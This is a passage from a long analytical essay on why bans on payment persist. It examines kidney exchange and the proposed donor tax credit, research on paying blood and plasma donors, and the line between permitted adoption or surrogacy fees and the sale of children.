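3. It looks for closed loops, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Most programmes allow only two or three pairs in a loop.
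4. It selects the set of loops with the highest total score, without using any pair twice. Each possible transplant earns points under rules that people have set, often with extra points for children and for patients who are hard to match.
5. Laboratories test the proposed matches again, and doctors, donors and patients may refuse.
6. The operations in a loop normally start at the same time. No court would force a donor to give up a kidney, so one whose wife had already received hers could otherwise go home.

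Choosing the loops is hard because arranging one swap can rule out others. Suppose there are four pairs, A, B, C and D. A can swap only with B, and D only with C, but B and C can also swap with each other. If a coordinator arranged the first swap she noticed, between B and C, two patients would get kidneys, but A and D would have nobody to swap with. If she matched A with B and C with D, all four patients would get kidneys. With hundreds of pairs and loops of three, no person could compare all the combinations, so programmes leave the choice to software that maximizes the score.

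Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger can also start a *chain*. She gives to the patient in one pair, that patient's donor gives to the patient in another pair, and so on. A chain can run for weeks or months because every pair receives a kidney before giving one. If a donor drops out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one.

American hospitals arranged their first exchange in 2000, but some hesitated to join until the Justice Department's opinion and the exemption settled the legal doubt in 2007. The House passed the exemption without a vote against it. Congress could accept exchanges easily because exchanges kept most of what people liked about donation. A husband still gives a kidney because he wants his wife to live, a rich couple can offer no more than a poor one, and no one gains by recruiting sellers in slums. Each exchange also saves Medicare years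 of dialysis bills.

Exchange now accounts for more than 1,000 American transplants a year, roughly a sixth of those from living donors. It has done less for patients who have nobody willing to give a kidney for them, or who have type O blood, since they can receive only from O donors and the pool has too few. One possible source of new pairs is poor countries, where many families have a willing donor but can't afford the surgery. In 2015 a Filipino couple joined an American chain, and a charity paid their costs. Roth and the surgeon Michael Rees argued that the savings on dialysis could fund many such exchanges. Some leaders of the Istanbul group objected that rich countries would be using poor ones as a source of organs. The proposal did not involve paying for the kidney, but a poor couple would get expensive surgery only because one of them had a kidney to give.

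### A $50,000 tax credit

The *End Kidney Deaths Act* would go further. Nicole Malliotakis, a Republican, and Josh Harder, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in April 2025. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger would get a tax credit of $10,000 in that year and in each of the next four. The credit is refundable, so a donor who owes no tax would get the full amount in cash. A donor must not know who will receive the kidney, or any other organ in a chain that starts with it. If the donor dies before the five years are over, the government would pay the rest at once. The plan would cover kidneys removed from 2027 and end after 2036.

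The Coalition to Modify NOTA, the main group campaigning for the bill, includes many people who have donated kidneys. It argues that only a few hundred Americans a year donate to strangers, and that even a few thousand more a year would save lives and pay for themselves by reducing dialysis costs. Opponents of paying donors include Francis Delmonico, a transplant surgeon who helped lead the work in Istanbul. They fear that money would attract people who can't afford to refuse it and make unpaid donation seem foolish. Spreading the payment over five yearly instalments would make it less attractive to people who need money immediately, but $50,000 is still a lot of money to someone who earns $20,000.

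Whether the credit counts as a payment depends on the purpose of the definition, but to a donor, $50,000 for a kidney is a payment in any form. The bill's drafters evidently saw the risk, because they added a clause stating that the credit "shall not be treated as valuable consideration". Congress used a similar clause to settle a real doubt about whether paired exchange involved payment, but here the clause would create an exception to the ban. By contrast, a Pennsylvania proposal would let donors deduct up to $10,000 of actual expenses from their taxable income, according to PhillyVoice's *Pa. senators mull tax cuts for organ donors and inheritance beneficiaries* (2026). At the state's tax rate of 3.07 per cent, that is worth at most $307, so a donor would still be out of pocket.

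Under the federal plan, however, the government would be the only buyer. Patients would pay nothing and couldn't get a kidney sooner by offering more. The plan would therefore reward donors without letting money decide who gets the kidneys, as it would in an ordinary market. In Radin's terms, this is incomplete commodification. It largely removes the objection that the rich would get the kidneys, but not the objection that no one should profit from giving an organ. Canadian legislators have recently endorsed the second view. Western Standard's *Senate unanimously passes bill to award national medals to living organ donors* quotes the medal bill's sponsor, a donor himself, calling the lack of payment "a good thing".

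The House sent the American bill to two committees in April 2025, and it has apparently not moved since. If it does not pass by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A more modest bill has come closer to passing. The Living Donor Protection Act would bar life, disability and long-term care insurers from refusing or overcharging people just because they had donated an organ, and would let workers take protected leave for the surgery. It offers donors no reward. A Senate committee approved the bill in February 2026. The National Kidney Foundation's *Living Donor Protection Act Reaches Senate HELP Committee Markup in Historic Milestone* (2026) describes nearly a decade of campaigning for it.

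Reports conflict on whether the Senate then passed the bill. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons (2026) announced on 2 December that the full Senate had passed it, and the American Liver Foundation (2026) repeated this the next day. Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026) shows the bill on an official list of floor business for 2 December, but the list gave no result. EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026) found no vote in the government's published record, where the latest entry dated from March. That article appeared 24 minutes after the surgeons' announcement, so the record had probably not been updated yet. Even if the Senate did pass the bill, the House must pass the same text, so it was not yet law on 3 December.

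### Why the ban has held

The evidence from Kermanshah and Chennai supports the view that the ban protects poor people who would sell a kidney in haste and regret it. It is stronger evidence against those trades than against a well-funded American scheme with years of medical care. The ban also does a kind of harm that the ban on slavery does not, since patients die for lack of kidneys. That harm has grown steeply since 1984, while Congress has kept the ban on cash. If the ban lasted because legislators kept weighing the harm it prevents against the harm it does, we would expect them at least to have run a trial of payment by now.

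Disgust probably explains why the ban began better than why it has lasted. Jacobs's plan horrified Congress, but most people in the 2017 survey accepted public payment. A firm minority of about a fifth can still block a change when supporters don't care enough to base their votes on it. A legislator who proposes payment risks the kind of outrage Tetlock measured, and gains little from patients, who are scattered and often too tired to campaign. The slow progress of the tax credit fits this explanation, but it fits the argument from corruption nearly as well.

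The ban is also fairly easy to enforce in a country that licenses its surgeons, so people mostly obey it there, and the trade has moved to countries with weaker supervision. The need remains, but patients have had other ways to meet part of it. Medicare keeps most of them alive on dialysis, at great expense, and kidney exchange and better use of organs from the dead have given tens of thousands of others a transplant. If American patients had been forced to choose between buying a kidney and dying within weeks, as they were before dialysis was widely available, Congress might have found the ban much harder to keep.

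## Blood and plasma: whether payment spoils the supply

US law bans paying people for their kidneys, even as an experiment, but it allows a blood service to offer donors a gift card. Researchers have therefore been able to test directly whether rewards damage the blood supply. The claim that they do comes from Richard Titmuss's book *The Gift Relationship* (1970). The book compared Britain, which relied on unpaid donors, with the United States, where charities, hospitals and businesses all collected blood.

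### Titmuss's case against paying

Titmuss thought payment makes blood more dangerous, discourages volunteers and wastes resources. In *The Gift of Blood*, an essay taken from the book, Titmuss (1971) estimated that American blood banks paid for about a third of the donations they collected in 1965–67. The share rose to about half when he included *plasma*, the liquid part of blood. Collectors can return the red cells to a plasma donor, who can then give again within days. Only about 7 per cent of the total came from people who gave freely to strangers. Most other unpaid donors were replacing blood that a patient had used or earning a claim on blood they might need later.

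Titmuss's argument that paid blood was dangerous depended on the fact that no laboratory test could then detect hepatitis in donated blood. Patients' safety therefore depended on donors telling the truth about their health. Donors who needed the five-dollar payment had a reason to lie, and those who needed it most were also more likely to be infected. In the most striking study Titmuss cited, doctors at the National Institutes of Health followed 68 heart-surgery patients. Hepatitis developed in 53 per cent of those who received almost entirely paid blood and in none of those who received almost entirely volunteers' blood. The study was small, and some of the paid blood came from a different region, which may have had more hepatitis.

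The evidence on waste was rougher. The economist Solow, reviewing the book in *Blood and Thunder*, estimated from Titmuss's figures that the United States wasted at least 10 per cent of its blood, while England and Wales wasted 1 or 2 per cent. Blood then kept for only about three weeks, and Titmuss attributed the American waste to paid donors coming too irregularly for blood banks to plan.

Some commercial blood banks were squalid. In 1955 a former banjo teacher and used-car salesman opened one in Kansas City with his wife, who called herself a nurse but had no licence in the area. One witness described worms all over the floor. When local hospitals dealt only with a non-profit bank, the Federal Trade Commission accused them of conspiring to restrain trade, and in 1966 it ruled against them. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1969. If the ruling had stood, hospitals that agreed among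 themselves to refuse paid blood would have been breaking the law.

### What Solow and Arrow doubted

Solow accepted that paid donors spread hepatitis and that the British system worked better, but not that payment drove volunteers away. He wrote that he had often missed his local blood drive, but never because there was a market in blood. He suspected instead that commercial blood banks had grown because volunteers gave too little. He also noted that Seattle wasted less than 2 per cent of its blood even though it had commercial blood banks. Britain differed from America in many other ways, including its National Health Service and its memories of wartime solidarity, and Solow thought a comparison of two countries could not show which difference mattered.

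Kenneth Arrow, another economist, objected that a market only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give blood can still do so when others are selling it. He also thought that a society should not use up "the scarce resources of altruistic motivation" where prices would work. The philosopher Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, replied that altruism may grow with use. In one experiment he mentions, drivers were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed someone else helping a stranded driver. Singer also had some evidence for what Radin later called the domino theory. A British donor told Titmuss that she had come forward because sick people can't get blood from supermarkets, a reason she would lose if they could.

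Singer also pointed to trends in the blood supply. Donations in England and Wales rose by 31 per cent between 1961 and 1967, while American banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less. In Japan, which began paying donors in the early 1950s, nearly all blood soon came from paid donors. We would expect these trends if payment crowds out giving, but also if Solow was right that blood banks started paying because they were short of volunteers.

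Later economists usually credit Titmuss with the claim that payment reduces the total supply of blood. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say he never made it. He thought payment would drive out volunteers, but that sellers might more than replace them. An experiment that offers a reward and counts the donors measures only the net change, so the total could rise even if some volunteers left.

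### A small payment in Gothenburg

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, ran what they believed was the first real test. Their subjects were 262 students at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, where paying blood donors is illegal, who did not already give blood. They divided the students at random among three rooms and asked whether they would take the health examination that new donors must pass. They offered students in the first room nothing, those in the second 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and those in the third a choice between taking the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

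| Share who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

About a third of the men agreed in each room. The fall among women was statistically significant, but the fall for the whole group was not. The researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and the difference between the sexes was only weakly significant, so the result could be partly due to chance. They also measured whether people agreed to an examination, not whether they gave blood. This limitation matters less than it might, because 78 per cent of the people examined at those sessions who were approved as donors gave blood within a year.

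The charity option added almost nothing to what a student could do with the 50 kronor, since she could have taken the money and given it away later. But it changed how her decision looked. Mellström and Johannesson think that people give blood partly to be seen as generous, by others and perhaps by themselves. A payment makes the motive ambiguous, and a visible chance to refuse it makes the motive clear again. If so, crowding out depends less on money as such than on whether a donor can still show that she isn't doing it for the money.

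### When the donors don't know they are being studied

Niza and colleagues searched for every published randomized trial of rewards for blood donors and found seven, with 93,328 participants. They could combine five of the trials, and estimated that rewards multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). If 10 people in 100 would donate without a reward, the best estimate is that about 12 would donate with one, but the data are compatible with anything from about 9 to about 15.

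Niza and colleagues go too far in concluding that rewards don't work and that Titmuss was therefore right to call them inefficient. The interval is wide enough to include a rise of half, which would greatly help a blood service that was running short. It does make a large fall unlikely, at least for rewards worth $3 to $15. There was even less evidence on quality, which only two of the trials measured. Gift cards and lottery tickets made no difference to it. The offer of a free cholesterol test slightly increased the share of donations that the service had to reject, perhaps because it attracted people who were worried about their health.

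Larger studies of real blood drives are more favourable to rewards. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and ran an experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more, without attracting a larger share of ineligible donors. But many of the extra donors had left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, so the total supply rose by less than donations at the drives with rewards.

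The same three economists offered gift cards of $5, $10 or $15 in an experiment that involved some 100,000 donors, according to Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism*. Donations rose overall, although they dipped just after the offer ended because some people had given earlier than they otherwise would have. One group received a card by surprise after donating. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report in *Rewarding Altruism?* that these people were less likely to donate later than people who had received nothing. This is evidence of crowding out, perhaps because the card changed how donors saw the donation they had already made.

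Other rewards worked better. Italian employees who give blood can take a paid day off, and University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* credits this with a 40 per cent rise in their yearly donations. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that these donors kept giving more often after they no longer qualified for the day off, the opposite of what one would expect from crowding out. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues) found that in Argentina only the more valuable rewards brought in more donors.

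### Why the findings disagree

In a World Bank blog post defending his own research, Macis counts 19 rewards that he and others had studied in the field, 18 of which increased donations. The exception, a free cholesterol test, had been among the most popular rewards in surveys, which shows that people can be poor at predicting what they will do.

Surveys tend to make payment look worse. Niza and colleagues cite one in which donors in an Italian town said they would stop giving if they were paid 10 euros in cash, but not if they got a voucher worth the same. *Not All Incentives Wash Out the Warm Glow* (Costa-Font, Jofre-Bonet and Yen, 2011) uses a survey of 8,821 people in 15 European countries, in which 14 per cent of those who had given blood thought donors should receive money, compared with 18 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap is small, and it concerns opinions about payment in general,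 which someone can oppose and still give blood when offered $10.

The Gothenburg students made a real choice, but they were offered cash and knew researchers were watching. The Red Cross donors thought they were at an ordinary blood drive, and their reward was a gift card, which can pass for a thank-you present. They got the card just for coming, so a donor who admitted to a risky illness still kept it and had no reason to lie. Titmuss, by contrast, was writing about sellers who got nothing if the blood bank turned them away. The finding that rewards did not harm safety may therefore depend on how these services gave them.

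Regular donors may also respond differently from new ones. In a Swiss study, lottery tickets brought in more of the people who seldom gave but had no effect on frequent donors, perhaps because frequent donors already have their own reasons to give. This can't explain the Gothenburg result, though, because the women who lost interest there had never given blood.

Titmuss most feared a country that gets used to buying blood over many years. None of these experiments reproduces that, and a gift card at one blood drive is a poor test of it. The evidence supports small rewards and counts against the view that any reward will drive donors away, but it leaves open what would happen if every hospital paid cash.

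### How payment for whole blood disappeared

The United States had mostly stopped paying for whole blood long before these experiments, but it never banned payment. In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy credits Titmuss with much of the change. In 1973 the federal government, citing hepatitis, announced a National Blood Policy that aimed for an all-volunteer system.

In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration began requiring every unit of blood for transfusion to be labeled as coming from a "paid donor" or a "volunteer donor". Solow had imagined something similar in 1971, as a joke about economists who would let poor patients buy risky blood at a discount. In practice, hospitals bought hardly any of the paid blood. A doctor who used it would have had trouble justifying the choice to a patient who later fell ill. The rule counts only cash, or things people can easily turn into cash, as payment. Time off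 work and T-shirts don't count, so a blood bank can reward its donors and still label their blood as volunteer.

The move to volunteers probably saved many lives. At the National Institutes of Health hospital, about a third of heart-surgery patients had been getting hepatitis. After 1970, when the hospital stopped using blood from paid donors and began testing for hepatitis B, about a tenth did. Because the two changes came together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Patients still caught hepatitis after both changes, because a second virus, now called hepatitis C, had no test until 1990. In 1986, the Cato Institute's *AIDS and the Blood Bankers* put the risk of hepatitis for transfusion patients at about 10 per cent, although nearly all their blood then came from volunteers.

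AIDS exposed a larger weakness in Titmuss's argument. Unpaid donors have no reason to lie, but in 1982 a donor with HIV usually didn't know he had anything to disclose. Volunteers' blood infected thousands of Americans before a test became available in 1985. Healy, in *The emergence of HIV in the U.S. blood supply*, asks why blood banks and plasma companies reacted differently to the same news. The companies began turning away donors from high-risk groups early in 1983. Many blood banks hesitated, partly because they depended on volunteers' goodwill and didn't want to insult them with questions about their sex lives. Titmuss expected reliance on gifts to keep blood safe, but it made some blood banks slower to screen donors.

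The companies' record was also poor. They made a clotting medicine for people with haemophilia by mixing plasma from 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors, according to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995). About half of the Americans with haemophilia caught HIV. If one donor in 10,000 carries a virus, a mixture from 20,000 donors has an 86 per cent chance of containing it, so even a very healthy group of volunteers would not have made the medicine safe. The companies needed a way to destroy the virus in the plasma.

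### Why plasma stayed a business

By the late 1980s manufacturers were treating plasma with heat or with detergents that break up viruses such as HIV and hepatitis C. These treatments would destroy red cells, so the safety of whole blood still depends on careful donor selection and on tests, which can miss a very recent infection.

| | Whole blood in the United States | Plasma for medicines in the United States |
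|---|---|---|
| How often a donor may give | About every eight weeks | Up to twice a week |
| How long it keeps | Red cells keep for about six weeks | Frozen plasma keeps for years |
| Protection against viruses | Donor selection and tests | The same, followed by treatment that destroys many viruses |
| What reaches the patient | A bag marked as paid or volunteer | A branded medicine made from thousands of donations |
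| Usual reward | Small gifts or nothing | Cash, often on a prepaid card |

The demand for plasma is also much harder for volunteers to meet. A year's treatment for one patient with a weak immune system takes about 130 donations, each lasting an hour or more. Many people will spare an hour every two months for a stranger, but few will do it twice a week. Those who do are often short of money, and for them donating is more like a part-time job than a gift. The economists John Dooley and Emily Gallagher found that when a plasma centre opens, young people living nearby take out fewer high-interest loans.

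That raises the worry about desperate sellers again, though less seriously than with kidneys, because the body replaces plasma. The worry is reasonable for people who give plasma a hundred times a year, since researchers know little about the effects over decades. Still, the extra cash may leave them better off than a payday loan would.

### Unpaid at home and paid abroad

The United States now supplies well over half of the world's plasma for medicines. Many of the countries that buy it refuse to pay their own donors. Britain has never paid its donors, but from the 1970s it imported American clotting medicine because it couldn't make enough. About 1,250 British people with bleeding disorders caught HIV from such medicines, many of them imported. In the late 1990s Britain stopped using its own plasma for fear that it might spread the human form of mad cow disease. In 2002 the government bought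 an American company that paid donors for plasma, and it owned the company for about a decade.

This is leakage across a border, as in transplant tourism, but it is legal and governments arrange it. A defender can argue, perhaps correctly, that the importing country keeps payment from crowding out its own volunteer donors. But if paying is wrong because it exploits poor people or degrades the body, paying a donor in Texas is as wrong as paying one in Leeds.

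The European Union faces the same conflict. Its 2024 regulation on *substances of human origin*, which include blood, tissues and cells, forbids financial incentives for donors. Most of it will apply from August 2027. It lets member states permit compensation, including a fixed allowance, so long as the amount leaves the donor no better off. That amount is hard to set, because twenty-five euros may barely cover an afternoon for an engineer and be a good wage for a student. Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic already give plasma donors fixed allowances, and they collect far more plasma per person than most of their neighbours. The regulation also lets hospitals go on using medicines made from the plasma of paid American donors, and Europe would struggle to treat its patients without them.

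Canada has moved further towards payment. Contaminated blood and blood products infected about 2,000 Canadians with HIV and as many as 30,000 with hepatitis C, and in 1997 a public inquiry recommended that donors of blood and plasma should not be paid. Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia all passed laws against payment, but the country imported most of its *immunoglobulin*, a plasma medicine for people with weak immune systems, from companies that paid American donors. Alberta repealed its ban in 2020. In 2022 Canadian Blood Services, the national charity that collects blood outside Quebec, agreed with the Spanish company Grifols that Grifols would pay Canadians for plasma and use it to make immunoglobulin for Canadian patients. Ontario's ban exempts the charity, which considers Grifols covered as its agent. Unions and health campaigners dispute this interpretation. Grifols opened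 paid centres in Ontario in 2025. The charity still takes whole blood only from unpaid donors.

### The same arm and two different rules

If the norm against payment lasted because it protected patients, it should have been strongest where payment did most harm. That roughly fits the pattern today, because manufacturers can destroy most dangerous viruses in plasma but nobody can do the same for red cells. It does not fit the 1970s and early 1980s, when Americans stopped paying for whole blood but kept paying for plasma. At that time a single infected seller could contaminate medicine for hundreds of people with haemophilia, so the case for unpaid donors was at least as good for plasma as for whole blood.

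Disgust explains the difference even less well. Blood and plasma come out of the same vein, and a person who finds it repulsive to sell one should feel the same about the other. Perhaps people react to what they can see. A bag of blood looks like part of someone's body, whereas immunoglobulin, which is made from plasma, comes in a branded box, and few patients ask whose it was. Governments that import it may be relying on this. Such a reaction would help explain why the trade causes so little scandal, but not why the trade exists.

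The difference is best explained by how much a country gives up to keep the norm against payment. Volunteers can supply nearly all the whole blood that a rich country needs, so a hospital that refuses paid blood gives up little. Countries that refuse to pay for plasma generally can't make enough immunoglobulin and import the rest. This corresponds to the item in the checklist drawn from Nadelmann's work on whether people can meet the demand in another way. American hospitals gave up paid blood without a ban, once it was labeled and volunteers were giving enough to replace it.

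## Children: where a forbidden sale ends and a permitted fee begins

An American couple who adopt a newborn through a private agency typically pay between $20,000 and $45,000, according to the student magazine Brown Political Review. The money covers the birth mother's medical care, lawyers, court fees and social workers. If the couple also paid the mother $10,000 for the baby, they would be committing a crime in most of the country. The ban on selling children restricts who may receive money in an adoption and for what.

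### Which payments the law allows

New Jersey's law in the 1980s was typical. Anyone who paid or accepted money in connection with placing a child for adoption faced three to five years in prison. The law exempted the fees of approved non-profit agencies and certain childbirth expenses. The main treaty on adoption between countries, signed at The Hague in 1993, similarly forbids "improper" financial gain but allows reasonable professional fees.

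In *Price and Pretense in the Baby Market*, the law professor Krawiec (2012) observes that few proposals cause as much outrage as letting people trade babies openly. She has also argued that the ban was never meant to end commerce in children, and that it limits what the mother can earn while agencies and other go-betweens profit without a similar limit. Defenders can answer that the ban is right to single out the mother, because she decides whether to part with the child and a social worker's salary doesn't tempt her to do so. That is true, but an agency that gets its full fee only if the adoption goes through has a reason to talk her into it.

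### A proposal to pay birth mothers

The best-known attack on the ban is *The Economics of the Baby Shortage* (1978), by the economist Elisabeth Landes and the law professor Richard Posner. American couples who wanted a healthy white baby were then waiting three to seven years, which Landes and Posner blamed on a price control. The law let adopters pay a mother's medical bills and some of her living costs, which seldom came to more than $3,000, but not compensate her for the rest of her lost earnings, the pain of labour or her wish to keep the child. So a woman with an unwanted pregnancy had little financial reason to choose adoption over having an abortion or raising the child herself. Some couples who couldn't get a baby legally bought one on the black market, for a reported $9,000 to $40,000.

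Landes and Posner estimated the unmet demand by comparing two groups of white women. Among those aged 50 or over who had ever married, 10.8 per cent had no children, while only 4.4 per cent of young wives expected to have none. They multiplied the difference by two million marriages a year, which gave about 130,000 couples who might want to adopt, compared with 37,000 actual adoptions by non-relatives. They called the estimate crude. It compares different generations, and many of the older women had been of childbearing age during the Depression, when some couples chose not to have children.

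They expected a legally sold baby to cost perhaps no more than a car. They reasoned that pregnancy burdens the birth mother but spares the adoptive mother the same burden, so the only net cost should be that of finding each other. This reasoning holds for a woman who could have borne a child herself. Most adopters couldn't, so adoption doesn't spare them a pregnancy, and the price would still have to be high enough to persuade another woman to carry a child for nine months and give it up.

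The most serious objection is that the child isn't a party to the sale. Landes and Posner admitted that free exchange is supposed to satisfy the people trading, which doesn't mean it benefits the child. They replied that agencies know almost nothing about a newborn's particular needs, and that a follow-up study had found privately adopted children doing as well as others in intelligence tests and at school, though worse on some psychological tests. They also thought that people take care of what they pay a lot for, since hardly anyone buys a television to smash it. But a child, unlike a television, can suffer if the buyer regrets the purchase. A couple who paid extra for a clever child might let a slow one see that they were disappointed.

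Landes and Posner acknowledged that open prices would rank babies by race, with white babies costing more. They suggested that publishing this ranking might worsen racial tension, but the ranking already existed. Some American adoption agencies have since charged lower fees for black babies than for white ones, so a ban on sale does not prevent pricing by race.

Their proposal was much more modest than its reputation. They discussed only newborns, would have kept the laws against child abuse, and favoured a minimal background check on buyers. As an experiment, they suggested that some agencies charge richer adopters more and use the surplus to pay pregnant women who were considering abortion to give birth and place the child for adoption. They thought some states could allow this without changing the law. The criticism was partly fair, though, because the section proposing the experiment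 is headed "Interim steps toward a full-fledged baby market".

They also offered a political reason why the ban lasts. A legal market would take business from well-organised adoption agencies, while the people who would gain are scattered and include babies not yet born. The agencies did lobby against private adoption. But this can't be the whole explanation, because countries where the state handles adoption also forbid the sale of children.

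### Baby M

In 1985 William Stern, a biochemist in New Jersey, signed a contract with Mary Beth Whitehead. She would conceive a child with his sperm, hand over the baby and give up her parental rights so that Stern's wife, Elizabeth, could adopt it. He would pay her $10,000 and pay the Infertility Center of New York $7,500 for arranging it. Whitehead gave up the baby three days after the birth, begged for her back the next day and fled with her to Florida. Police recovered the child four months later.

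A trial judge upheld the contract. On appeal, the Sterns argued that they had paid for Whitehead's services, not for a child. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected this argument in *Matter of Baby M* (1988), mainly because of when the money was due. Whitehead would get the $10,000 only after surrendering the baby and doing her part to end her parental rights. She would get nothing if she miscarried before the fourth month, and only $1,000 if the baby was stillborn, although she would have done all the work of a pregnancy. Elizabeth Stern was also not a party to the contract, presumably because the baby-selling law would have applied to her as the adopter.

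The stillbirth clause is good but not conclusive evidence of a sale. Many lawyers are paid only if they win, and people don't regard that as selling verdicts. Whitehead's contract differs because it made payment depend on her giving up her parental rights, and a law against selling children is meant to prevent such payments.

The judges also found that the Infertility Center had ignored its psychologist, who had warned that Whitehead might find it hard to give up a child and had recommended looking into this further. The center told neither Whitehead nor the Sterns about the warning, and the judges thought it was protecting its fee. An intermediary's fee could therefore do harm even under a strict ban on paying the mother.

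The court voided the contract and restored Whitehead as the legal mother, but gave custody to William Stern because it judged this best for the child. It allowed unpaid surrogacy, as long as the woman could change her mind, and left the legislature free to permit paid contracts.

### Different answers elsewhere

Two years earlier, Kentucky's highest court had considered a similar kind of contract and reached the opposite conclusion. Justice Leibson (1986), in *Surrogate Parenting Associates, Inc. v. Commonwealth ex rel. Armstrong*, wrote for the majority that the ban on buying children was meant to stop brokers from tempting pregnant women with money. He reasoned that a surrogate agrees before she conceives, so she is not trying to escape an unwanted pregnancy. She could also change her mind after the birth and lose only the fee. One of the two dissenting judges called the contract's careful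 wording "an obvious subterfuge".

The judges on the two courts disagreed about whether this was a sale, but none suggested that parents should be free to sell their children. Leibson's point about timing has some force, because a woman who has not yet conceived can refuse the money more easily. But the New Jersey judges thought a decision made that early was uninformed, since a woman cannot know before a pregnancy how attached she will become to the child.

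*In vitro* fertilisation changed the argument by making *gestational surrogacy* possible. Doctors implant an embryo made from another woman's egg, so the surrogate is not the child's genetic mother. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Anna Johnson, a nurse who had agreed to carry Mark and Crispina Calvert's embryo for $10,000. The Calverts owed her instalments both during and after the pregnancy, and the majority held that they were paying for gestation and labour. The court decided that Crispina was the mother, so Johnson had no parental rights to sell.

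This reasoning is partly circular. Both women had a biological claim to be the mother, and the majority chose Crispina because the contract showed that she had intended to raise the child. The court thus used the contract to help establish that Johnson was not the mother, then held that the contract did not pay a mother for her child. Justice Kennard, dissenting, would have decided who the mother was by what was best for the child.

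The surrogacy industry survived the New Jersey decision, although the president of an adoption lobby told Christianity Today afterwards that the ruling "could be the death knell" for it. New Jersey made gestational contracts enforceable in 2018 and let couples cover the surrogate's living expenses. New York legalized paid gestational surrogacy from 2021, and Michigan repealed its criminal ban in 2024. In *Property Rights in Children*, Adler and Alvarez note that almost all American states now permit contracts that assign parental rights in some form. They conclude that almost all states permit the sale of babies, though few of the legislators who voted for these laws would describe them that way.

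In Britain a surrogate may receive only reasonable expenses unless a judge approves more. But the judge decides after the birth, when the child is usually already living with the couple who paid. Refusing to make them the legal parents because they paid too much would mostly hurt the child, so judges have approved payments well above expenses. Any ban on selling children has this weakness, because once a family has formed, undoing the sale may be worse for the child than letting it stand.

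### Bans that follow citizens abroad

Other countries have become stricter. Italy has banned both paid and unpaid surrogacy since 2004, but couples could go to California or Ukraine and come home with a child. In October 2024 the Italian Senate voted 84 to 58 to approve a law that lets courts punish Italians for surrogacy abroad, even where it is legal. Offenders face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to a million euros.

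The law is easier to enforce against some people than others. Two men who return from America with a newborn will attract questions, while a man and a woman may not, although by most estimates the great majority of Italian couples who use surrogates are heterosexual. The witnesses and medical records will also often be in a country that does not treat surrogacy as a crime.

United Nations experts have disagreed about when paying a surrogate amounts to buying a child. In 2018 the special rapporteur on the sale of children, Maud de Boer-Buquicchio, concluded that commercial surrogacy as usually practised is the sale of a child. But she thought it need not be if the surrogate was the legal mother at birth, had no duty to hand over the child, and kept her full payment whatever she decided. Few couples would accept those terms, but the terms separate payment for the surrogate's service from payment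 for the child more clearly than the contracts in New Jersey or California did.

In 2025 Reem Alsalem, another rapporteur, who covers violence against women and girls, called for states to abolish all surrogacy, including unpaid arrangements. She wanted a treaty banning it and penalties for clients, clinics and agencies, but not for surrogates. Rapporteurs can't bind governments. Her proposal would remove the need to distinguish a fee for surrogacy from payment for a child, but it would also forbid a woman from carrying a child for her sister.

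### False papers

International adoption shows how people can sell children even when every official payment is a permitted fee. A couple pay a foreign agency, which pays or donates to an orphanage. The orphanage pays someone to find children, and the finder buys a baby from a poor family, deceives the parents or steals the child. A false document then states that the parents are dead or unknown. The adoption then looks lawful, and the couple may believe they have rescued an orphan. The law professor David Smolin calls this *child laundering*. He and his wife adopted two sisters from India and later learned that the girls' mother had never agreed to give them up. In *Baby Markets*, Goodwin cites Smolin's view that economic forces influence American adoptions more than people usually admit.

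South Korea sent at least 140,000 children abroad for adoption after the Korean War, nearly 9,000 of them in 1985. In March 2025 its Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that agencies had registered children as orphans when their parents were known, and had sent some abroad without proper consent. If a child died or went back to its parents, an agency might send another child under the same name. The government let agencies set the fees they charged foreign adopters and the donations they demanded, some of which they used to obtain more children. Of the 367 adoptees who had complained, the commission recognised 56 as victims of human rights violations. It suspended its inquiry in April with most of the other cases undecided. President Lee Jae-myung apologised in October.

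In China, foreign adopters had to donate about $3,000 to the orphanage. In 2005 police in Hunan province uncovered a ring that had been selling babies to orphanages for a few hundred dollars each, so an orphanage could make a large profit on a child without charging a price. Foreigners have adopted more than 160,000 Chinese children since 1992. China ended the programme in 2024, except for foreigners adopting stepchildren or the children of close relatives, and gave no detailed reason. The government may have wanted to prevent abuses like those in Hunan, but it was also worried about a falling birth rate, and far fewer healthy babies were reaching its orphanages.

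Fewer children now cross borders for adoption. Americans adopted nearly 23,000 children from abroad in 2004 and fewer than 1,300 in 2023. Some of the demand has probably shifted to surrogacy, which has also moved from country to country. When India and Thailand closed their clinics to foreigners in 2015, agencies sent clients to Cambodia, and after Cambodia banned surrogacy in 2016, they turned to other countries, including Georgia.

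### A ban that hardly anyone opposes

Almost no politician wants to legalize the sale of children. Those who want to allow a payment don't need to, because they can argue that it is a fee, an expense or a donation, much as the sponsors of the kidney tax credit wrote that the credit was not "valuable consideration". Opponents of an accepted practice can argue that it is really a sale. So the ban can last for generations even as it comes to cover fewer acts in Michigan and more in Italy.

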